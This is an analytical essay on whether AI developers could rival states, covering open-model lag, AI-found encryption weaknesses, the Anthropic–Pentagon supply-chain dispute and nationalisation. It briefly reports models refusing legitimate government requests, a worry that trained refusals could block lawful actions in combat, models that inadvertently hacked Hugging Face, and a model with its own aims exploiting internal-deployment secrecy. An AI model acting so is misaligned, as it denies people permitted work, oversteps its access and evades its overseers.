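| Published | What the researchers compared | How far the best open-weight models were behind |
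|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber capability (Semafor) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so they do not establish that the gap is widening, but they also give little support to Semafor's headline. They show that followers can stay close with far fewer resources. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A gap of a few months would be hard to explain if returns to scale in AI were very strong.

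All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so a company whose public models are three months ahead might be much further ahead internally.

### Why cheap AI need not spread control

AI prices are falling quickly enough to suggest that everyone will soon have powerful AI. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a test of PhD-level science on which OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

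Low prices let more people use AI, in the sense of buying what it produces. They don't give those people control, which is the ability to inspect a model, change it, or keep running it when its maker objects. A newspaper that pays a fraction of a cent for each answer can use the model but doesn't control it. The developer still holds the weights and can raise the price, alter the model's behaviour or close the newspaper's account.

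Cheaper AI is useful for tasks of a fixed size, such as routine audits, but much less useful against an opponent who is also buying more of it. Suppose a developer can spend a thousand times as much on AI as a university that studies its products. If the price falls 13-fold each year, each can buy 13 times as much after a year, and the developer still has a thousand times as much as the university. But if checking all the software in a city's water system costs $1 million today, the same check would cost the university about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after.

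Open-weight models spread control of AI, but only of capabilities that the leading developers had some months earlier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier. People who run these models keep a capability that no company can withdraw. But Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper at each level of performance, so open models threaten those companies less than it might seem.

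Developers also choose who gets the capabilities that matter most for security. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model widely but at first reserve its strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). This was probably a sensible precaution, but it also meant that a company decided, at least initially, who could defend themselves with the best tools.

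### How much AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's argument begins with AI that greatly accelerates AI research. The public evidence mostly shows how much developers use AI for this work, which is a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024 and now writes most of the code at the leading developers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

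Writing code is only part of research. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and left the other half as slow as before, the laboratory would move only twice as fast. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the time the work takes, including the time spent choosing experiments and interpreting results, and some of the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Experiments on large models occupy scarce chips for days or weeks, and even a cleverer researcher would still have to run some, though perhaps fewer.

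Tests of whole jobs suggest that people are still needed for much of the work. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. But AI already produces original results in some fields. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Cryptography, like mathematics, suits AI because it needs few slow experiments.

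The case for a large acceleration rests on how fast the supply of AI labour is growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) start from three trends. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements after training added roughly another factor of three. Together these amount to more than a 30-fold annual increase in effective training, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do what researchers do, total research labour will grow so quickly that the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade.

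That tenfold figure is for technology in general, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields with slow or costly experiments to speed up less. It also assumes that AI matches human researchers, which it does not yet do in every field. But even a smaller speedup would affect a government, because its procedures would not speed up at the same rate. They illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

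### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model to speed up its research without releasing the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some to be used only internally.

Developers have a strong reason to use their models for AI research, because AI researchers are among their scarcest and most expensive workers. A model that can do some of their work helps to build a better model, which can do more of it. Stix and colleagues describe the result as a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is best placed to get further ahead. A public release reduces this advantage by giving rivals the model's answers to learn from and revealing how far the company has come. Developers may therefore release less as their models become more useful for research.

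Keeping a model private would be expensive for a developer. Anthropic needs money from customers or investors to cover computing costs of nearly $10 billion a quarter, and a model that nobody outside the company can use brings in no revenue. A developer could get around this by selling a weaker model and keeping a stronger one for itself. Since every developer tests its models for a while before releasing them, the gap between the two models is a better measure of its hidden power than the existence of an unreleased model.

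Internal deployment also changes who can act as a check. Some of a public model's millions of users will find its faults and complain, but an internal model may have only a few hundred users, all of them employees. It may also run with fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's systems. Stix and colleagues fear that a developer could use internal deployment to accumulate economic and political power without outsiders noticing, and that a model with aims of its own could exploit the same secrecy. They reviewed more than twenty American and European laws and proposals and found that "deploy" could in most cases be read to include internal use. An existing law might therefore already apply, but a regulator would first need to know that there was a model to inspect.

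How much AI labour a developer can use internally depends on chips. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that up to nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. The world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, according to Epoch AI. A developer that directed a large share of that capacity to its own research would have a bigger workforce than any government laboratory, and almost nobody outside the developer would see what it was working on.

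### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case gives an idea of what developers can learn in private. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, phones and armies use it, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that take far too long to solve without the key. Because a large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, the US standards agency NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

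*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs the week the news came out. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had told the government about new discoveries that affected cryptography already in use (NSA, 2026). The agency did not name the algorithms or the companies.

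On Thursday Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that this discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Monday's. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Bitcoin plunged that week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

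For a time, then, two companies knew something about the security of the whole internet that most governments and nearly all of its users did not. The NSA employs many codebreakers and may have known some of it already, but it credited the companies in its announcement. Britain, a close ally with a strong agency of its own, learned of it from Washington. University cryptographers would normally test such a claim, but they still can't. They were able to test the attacks on two algorithms that Anthropic published in July, which did not endanger any working system. The public now depends on the companies and two intelligence agencies to know how serious the weaknesses are.

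This is strong evidence that developers can acquire important knowledge before anyone outside does, but weak evidence that they can overpower a state. Both companies reported what they had found, and the government helped decide what to tell the public. Knowing about a mathematical weakness is also different from having a working tool for reading other people's messages. Anthropic, OpenAI and the British agency all see no immediate threat to the public, and the agency does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The two companies made their findings separately, within months of each other, which also suggests that neither could have relied on being the only one to know.

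Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responded by reminding the companies of their commitments in a "White House Accord". Such commitments are valuable, but they are hard to enforce if officials cannot tell what a company has found, as could have happened if one company had been a year ahead and had kept quiet.

### Does defence need the leader's AI?

The cryptography case also counts against Cotra's claim that only the leader's AI can defend against the leader's AI. AI found the weaknesses, but the remedy is public standards that a bank can adopt without AI. Martin says about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. Replacing old equipment is the difficult part, because some devices contain cryptography that nobody can update.

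Most software has no such general remedy. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of the signatories sell AI for defence, so they stand to gain from the warning, but a recent incident supports it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

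The signatories also wrote that AI is giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. The balance between attack and defence may depend less on who has the best model than on who acts first. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model six or seven months behind the frontier, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A better model would help Firefox's makers find weaknesses, but they could have removed this opportunity for attackers by delivering the fixes as soon as they published them.

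Cotra's claim is most convincing for threats that keep changing, such as an AI that finds new weaknesses faster than anyone can repair the old ones. Even then, a defender can examine its own code at leisure, disconnect vital systems and use a slightly weaker model long before the attack. These advantages may be enough against an attacker who is three months ahead at today's pace, but it would be rash to rely on them against one whose lead is equivalent to 2.5 years.

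### Do companies already rival states?

Three years before Cotra, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the developer Inflection AI, made a broader claim in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They describe an emerging "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the sort of power in their own domains that only states used to have. They argue that outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI can do, who may use it and for what, while governments understand the technology less well and make rules too slowly to keep up. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore want AI companies to attend international summits and sign the resulting agreements alongside states.

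Bremmer and Suleyman's argument about knowledge has held up well, as the December findings show, but their argument about control has held up less well. They expected open models to take two or three years to match the leading developers' models, and the lag is now well under a year. They allowed for this by arguing that even if small companies overtook the big ones, AI would still develop outside government. But a capability held by hundreds of small companies presents a government with a very different problem from one held by a single company. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic also showed that a state can hurt a leading developer. And most of the power Bremmer and Suleyman describe is a company's power over its own products, which falls far short of power over the state.

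The main objection to both arguments is that a developer's power depends on things a state can control. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. The data centre is under the jurisdiction of the state where it stands, uses as much electricity as a city, and cannot be moved abroad quickly. Governments already use the supply chain for its chips as a weapon. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in that supply. A developer also needs courts to enforce its contracts for computing power, and banks to hold its money.

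A developer's staff live under its government, and there are few of them relative to its revenue. Epoch AI puts annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public firms. A small workforce makes a developer easier to investigate because there are fewer people to question. It also means that fewer people need to agree before the company does something dangerous, and AI that replaced researchers would reduce that number further.

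Slow adoption is another reason for doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change more slowly than the technology. Even a very capable model gives its owner little power until factories, offices and armies use it. However, Stanford HAI finds that AI has reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. But many people can use a chatbot every day before hospitals or ministries reorganise their work around one, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this deeper change to be slow.

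Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better against the technopolar thesis than against Cotra's. The leading developer she describes can use its AI on its own research without waiting for hospitals or ministries to adopt it, so slow adoption elsewhere could even widen its lead. The developer would face the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe when it tried to turn that lead into physical power. Weapons need materials, factories and tests, all of which officials could notice, so building an army in secret would be much harder than training a model in secret.

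The more likely danger is that a government comes to depend too heavily on a developer to use its power against that developer. Officials can disconnect a data centre, but if the police, the tax authority and the air force all rely on the model running there, disconnecting it would disable them too. A developer could reach this position just by selling the best product. At present, the leading developer has close rivals that the government could switch to. If those rivals began to fall behind, the government would have a reason to act while it still could.

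## Could a government take control of the developers?

A government that wanted more control over a developer could begin by changing the terms on which it buys AI, and could end by owning the company. For the United States, the range looks roughly like this, from the mildest means to the most complete:

| Means | Main legal basis | What the government gains | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing terms** | Ordinary procurement law | Conditions on the AI it buys | Binds only companies that want to sell |
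| **Security designation** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Power to exclude a supplier, including as a subcontractor | Written findings; covers government information systems, not all business |
| **Export control** | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A veto over sending chips, software or know-how abroad | No general power over releases at home; mostly exempts published software |
| **Compelled production** | Defense Production Act of 1950 | First place in the queue for goods and services | Needs periodic renewal by Congress; may not extend to a product the company doesn't make |
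| **Equity stake** | No general statute; deals under laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Shares, and sometimes a veto over company decisions | Needs the company's consent and usually public money |
| **Seizure or ownership** | Old mobilisation laws for some plants; otherwise a new act of Congress | Direct command | Compensation, and no seizure on the president's word alone |

A government can set purchasing terms without a new law, because no company is entitled to a government contract. In July 2025 President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI. A developer can avoid such terms by not selling to the government, but one that trains a single model for all its customers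 may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone.

Security designations also affect a supplier's dealings with other contractors. Congress wrote § 3252 after worrying in 2010 about foreign attacks on military networks. That statute lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The head of any agency can use § 4713, from 2018, which covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Both statutes require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

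Export law has already come close to covering the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The rule would not have let officials stop a developer from releasing a model to Americans.

The Defense Production Act, the strongest standing power, lets a president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model without safeguards is a product it doesn't supply. The government could answer that the Act also lets a president allocate services and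 facilities directly, and it is hard to say who would win.

The US government would have to bargain with a developer for an equity stake. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, most of which Intel was already due to receive. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, with a veto over decisions such as closing plants, in return for approving a Japanese takeover. A developer that needs no grant or approval can decline such an offer, but one that wants federal land, electricity or contracts may not feel free to.

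Of the ways a president could take control of an AI developer, outright seizure has the least legal support. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain priority orders for the armed forces. That law was written with factories in mind, and a court might not accept that a language model is a plant's output. Permanent ownership would require a new law and fair compensation, which would be an enormous sum for a company like Anthropic.

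### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Only the milder of these powers have been seriously tested on a frontier developer. The fullest account of this is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin sets out the mostly undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. From March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, whose looser terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting,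 and in July 2025 it awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the same two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

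When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin later observed, these threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

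Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation under both statutes on 3 March.

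The lost contract mattered little by itself. Spread over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Hegseth's order banning military contractors from doing business with Anthropic was far more dangerous. Amazon and Google both work for the military, and both rent computing power to Anthropic. Taken literally, the order would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and could have left Anthropic without the computing power it needs to operate.

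Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, made the government's written case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and told him they were "very close". By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

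### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case covered § 3252, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and went to Lin in San Francisco.

Lin's preliminary injunction in March blocked all three measures while the case continued. Her order, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, restored the situation that existed before 27 February and left officials free to do anything that would have been lawful then. The government appealed on 2 April. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) and the trade publication MeriTalk both reported that this left Anthropic protected against only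 one of the two designations. Contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts but could use it for other work.

The final rulings followed the same split:

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Does a supplier need hostile intent to be a risk?** | Yes | No |
| **Did the government punish speech?** | Yes | No, it responded to a refused contract term |
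| **Did Anthropic get fair process?** | No | Yes |
| **Result** | Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

Lin first examined the technical case for the designation and found little to support it. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon and cloud providers test the security of each new model before operational use. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and that this violated the First Amendment. She also found that they had acted without first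 giving the company a hearing, and had stretched a law about saboteurs to cover an open disagreement.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result through different reasoning. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic's contract had also led to a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude in a military operation overseas. The majority thought this gave officials enough reason to doubt that Claude would work when they needed it.

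The harder step was fitting that doubt into the statute. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to grant something, so neither word requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the key line, that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

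The majority rejected the free speech claim because of the order of events, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) recounts at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded with a $200 million contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause, so the majority saw the refusal, not the advocacy, as the cause.

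Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote § 4713 against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that a supplier that puts its restrictions in a contract deceives nobody. She thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also violated the First Amendment.

Her reading seems more natural. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and general words in that position normally take their meaning from the specific ones before them. The majority can reply that the list also includes "extract data", which a supplier could do without malice. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates points to a narrower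 purpose.

The majority's factual case is also weaker than its summary suggests. The government relied heavily on one refusal that occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the overseas operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

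However, the worry about refusals remains even if there is no hidden switch. A model that has learned to avoid certain actions might avoid a legitimate one in circumstances that nobody tested, and in combat people could die as a result. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas made this point at the hearing in May, saying that even without a kill switch, "The model is unpredictable." Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a model can stop buying it. That would be less intrusive, and the statute requires officials to consider less intrusive measures first. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

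The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

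### A veto or a punishment?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. This is a serious democratic objection, because voters elect the president and Congress to decide what the armed forces may do, and they did not elect Amodei. If a few companies supply the AI in most weapons and intelligence systems, their terms of use could restrict the military as laws do, but the public could not dismiss the executives who write them. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called the company in real time. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably find having to make that call intolerable.

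The objection is weaker than it looks, because a supplier can block a buyer's plans only if the buyer has no other supplier. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI did announce its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic could withhold its own product, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

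On the other reading, the government punished a critic. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why Trump barred Anthropic from agencies outside the dispute, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, or why Hegseth tried to cut it off from companies whose work for Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. Those measures make more sense as a warning to others. The D.C. Circuit did not have to justify them because its case concerned only the Pentagon's own supply chain. The two rulings therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest, though they differ on the government's motive.

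Each reading is therefore partly right, but about a different action. The government had good reason to insist on choosing how it fights, but it could have kept that choice by ending the contract, and the wider bans went well beyond what it needed. The democratic objection would be much stronger against a developer with no close rival.

By the standard of a stable balance, the result is mixed. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and stayed in business. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but it filed to sell shares to the public a month after losing in court in Washington. The government replaced Anthropic as a supplier. Lin ruled against the executive on the bans that threatened Anthropic most. From civil society, 15 groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including 149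 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. One brief supported the government.

But Anthropic was unusually well placed to resist, because it had billions in revenue from other customers and could afford two lawsuits at once. A small company that earned half its income from defence contractors might have given in on 24 February, and the public might never have heard about it.

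### What the rulings mean for other developers

The September ruling matters more to other developers than the August one. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under § 4713, so the majority's reading of the statute will govern later cases unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. Lin's August decision binds the parties to that case, but other judges don't have to follow it. An administration that wanted to exclude another developer could rely on § 4713 alone and avoid the California courts.

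The majority's reasoning allows exclusion on broad grounds. Henderson warned that a contractor now counts as a risk if it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Every leading developer has a usage policy and trains its models to refuse some requests. CCIA fears that ordinary licensing terms could now expose a company to the same treatment as a foreign spy. The official must still give reasons, notify the supplier and consider milder measures, but the majority was willing to defer to the Pentagon on most of this.

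The ruling also gives developers that want to keep their restrictions a reason to avoid military contracts from the start. If they do, the work would go to companies with fewer scruples or greater need of the money. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that companies risk punishment for turning down the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

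Lin's reasoning gives developers more protection, especially if they refuse publicly. A government may drop a supplier for any ordinary reason, including the supplier's terms, as long as it does not penalise the supplier for criticising the government. A company that argues in public, as Anthropic did, can point to the First Amendment, while one that refuses quietly has to rely on its right to a hearing and the limits of the statute.

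### The case for nationalisation

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. If he had, the company would have stayed in private hands and kept paying for its chips and staff, while the Pentagon decided how to use its model. That would have been a partial nationalisation, in which the government commands a developer without fully owning it.

One argument for government control is that if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, the people who direct it will shape everyone else's lives, and in a democracy such people should answer to voters. Congress set a precedent after the Second World War, when it decided that nuclear technology was too dangerous for private hands. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissile material and the plants that produced it. A civilian commission ran the programme so that the army would not control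 it either.

The other argument is about national security. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that a superintelligence should be under the command of the state, which has a tested chain of command and a constitution, rather than a chief executive. He thought the project would probably be closer to a joint venture than a military seizure of the laboratories, with developers and cloud companies working for the government much as Lockheed Martin does.

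It is too early to call that forecast wrong, but events so far have not matched it. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to join a national project more or less willingly. In 2026, the government and a leading developer fell out over what the AI should do, and the government responded by pushing the company away. His argument about theft also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew, because a government can require or supply better security without owning the company.

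The democratic argument has a similar gap, because state ownership puts AI under the control of whoever runs the state, and that control is democratic only if voters, legislators and judges can still check that person. A government laboratory would report to the president. Much of its work would be secret, so only a few members of Congress would see it. Judges who already defer to the Pentagon about a private supplier would probably defer to it even more about its own staff.

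### The case against

The most familiar objection is that governments innovate badly. The record is mixed, since the Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years and Apollo reached the Moon in eight. But those projects each had a single goal that everyone could recognise. Frontier AI has millions of customers with different needs, and rival developers find out what works by trying different approaches. A single owner would probably try fewer. Some researchers would also leave.

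Money is another obstacle. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending this year equal to about half the proposed defence budget. Not all of that is for AI, and a nationalised developer would still have paying customers. But Congress would have to approve large sums every year for a technology that changes every few months, and a budget dispute could leave a data centre half built.

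Critics of state ownership worry about political control at least as much as lost innovation. More than a billion people use AI, many of them to look up facts and form opinions. If the state owned the main models, each new administration could change their answers about elections, history or the administration itself. Trump's order on ideological neutrality applies only to models the government buys. Ownership would remove that limit, and citizens might have no independent model for comparison.

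I think the strongest objection to a government takeover is that it would remove a check on the executive. The Anthropic dispute shows how that check works. Anthropic could object to mass surveillance because it was outside the government, with its own income, its own lawyers and a chief executive whom the president could not dismiss. In a government laboratory, someone with the same objection could have written an internal memo, and could have resigned or leaked it at some personal risk, but could not have withheld the model.

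Private ownership is a weak form of this check. OpenAI took the Pentagon's business within hours, and a developer may object to one abuse and profit from another. Nothing obliges a company to refuse, and its shareholders may prefer that it doesn't. Still, having several developers that might refuse offers more protection than relying on a single agency that can't.

The nuclear precedent also supports the critics. In 1954, only eight years after it created the monopoly, Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence, having decided that the state could control the dangerous parts of the technology without owning the whole industry. The comparison is imperfect because uranium is scarce and easy to count, while anyone can copy a set of weights. But it shows that whether the public should be able to forbid a dangerous act is a separate question from whether the government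 should run the business. Supporters of nationalisation tend to combine the two, though the case for the first is much stronger.

Equity stakes fall between the two and create a conflict of interest. A government that owns a tenth of a developer profits when its shares rise, so strict regulation costs the government money. It also has a reason to favour that developer over rivals in which it owns nothing.

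### China's settled relationship

China shows that a government can exert control over AI developers without owning them outright. Most of its leading developers are private companies that compete hard. But rules from 2023 require them to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. The service's output must also uphold "core socialist values". The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to support intelligence work. The Communist Party has cells inside large companies, and a state-backed investor holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

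The closest Chinese counterpart to the Anthropic dispute is the case of Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, they stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from going public in what would have been the largest share sale ever. Ma disappeared from public view for months, and in 2023 he gave up control of Ant. He had no independent court to appeal to, and no former judges or employees of rival companies filed briefs on his behalf, as they did for Anthropic. Anthropic's executives said harsher things about their government, won one of their two lawsuits, and are taking their company public.

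Chinese developers do have some bargaining power. The party needs growth, jobs and technology that can compete with America's. When the economy weakened, the party eased its campaign against technology companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a public meeting. But the party can withdraw that relief. A company can ask for better treatment, delay, or quietly avoid a sensitive product, but it cannot refuse the party in public, defeat it in court and continue operating.

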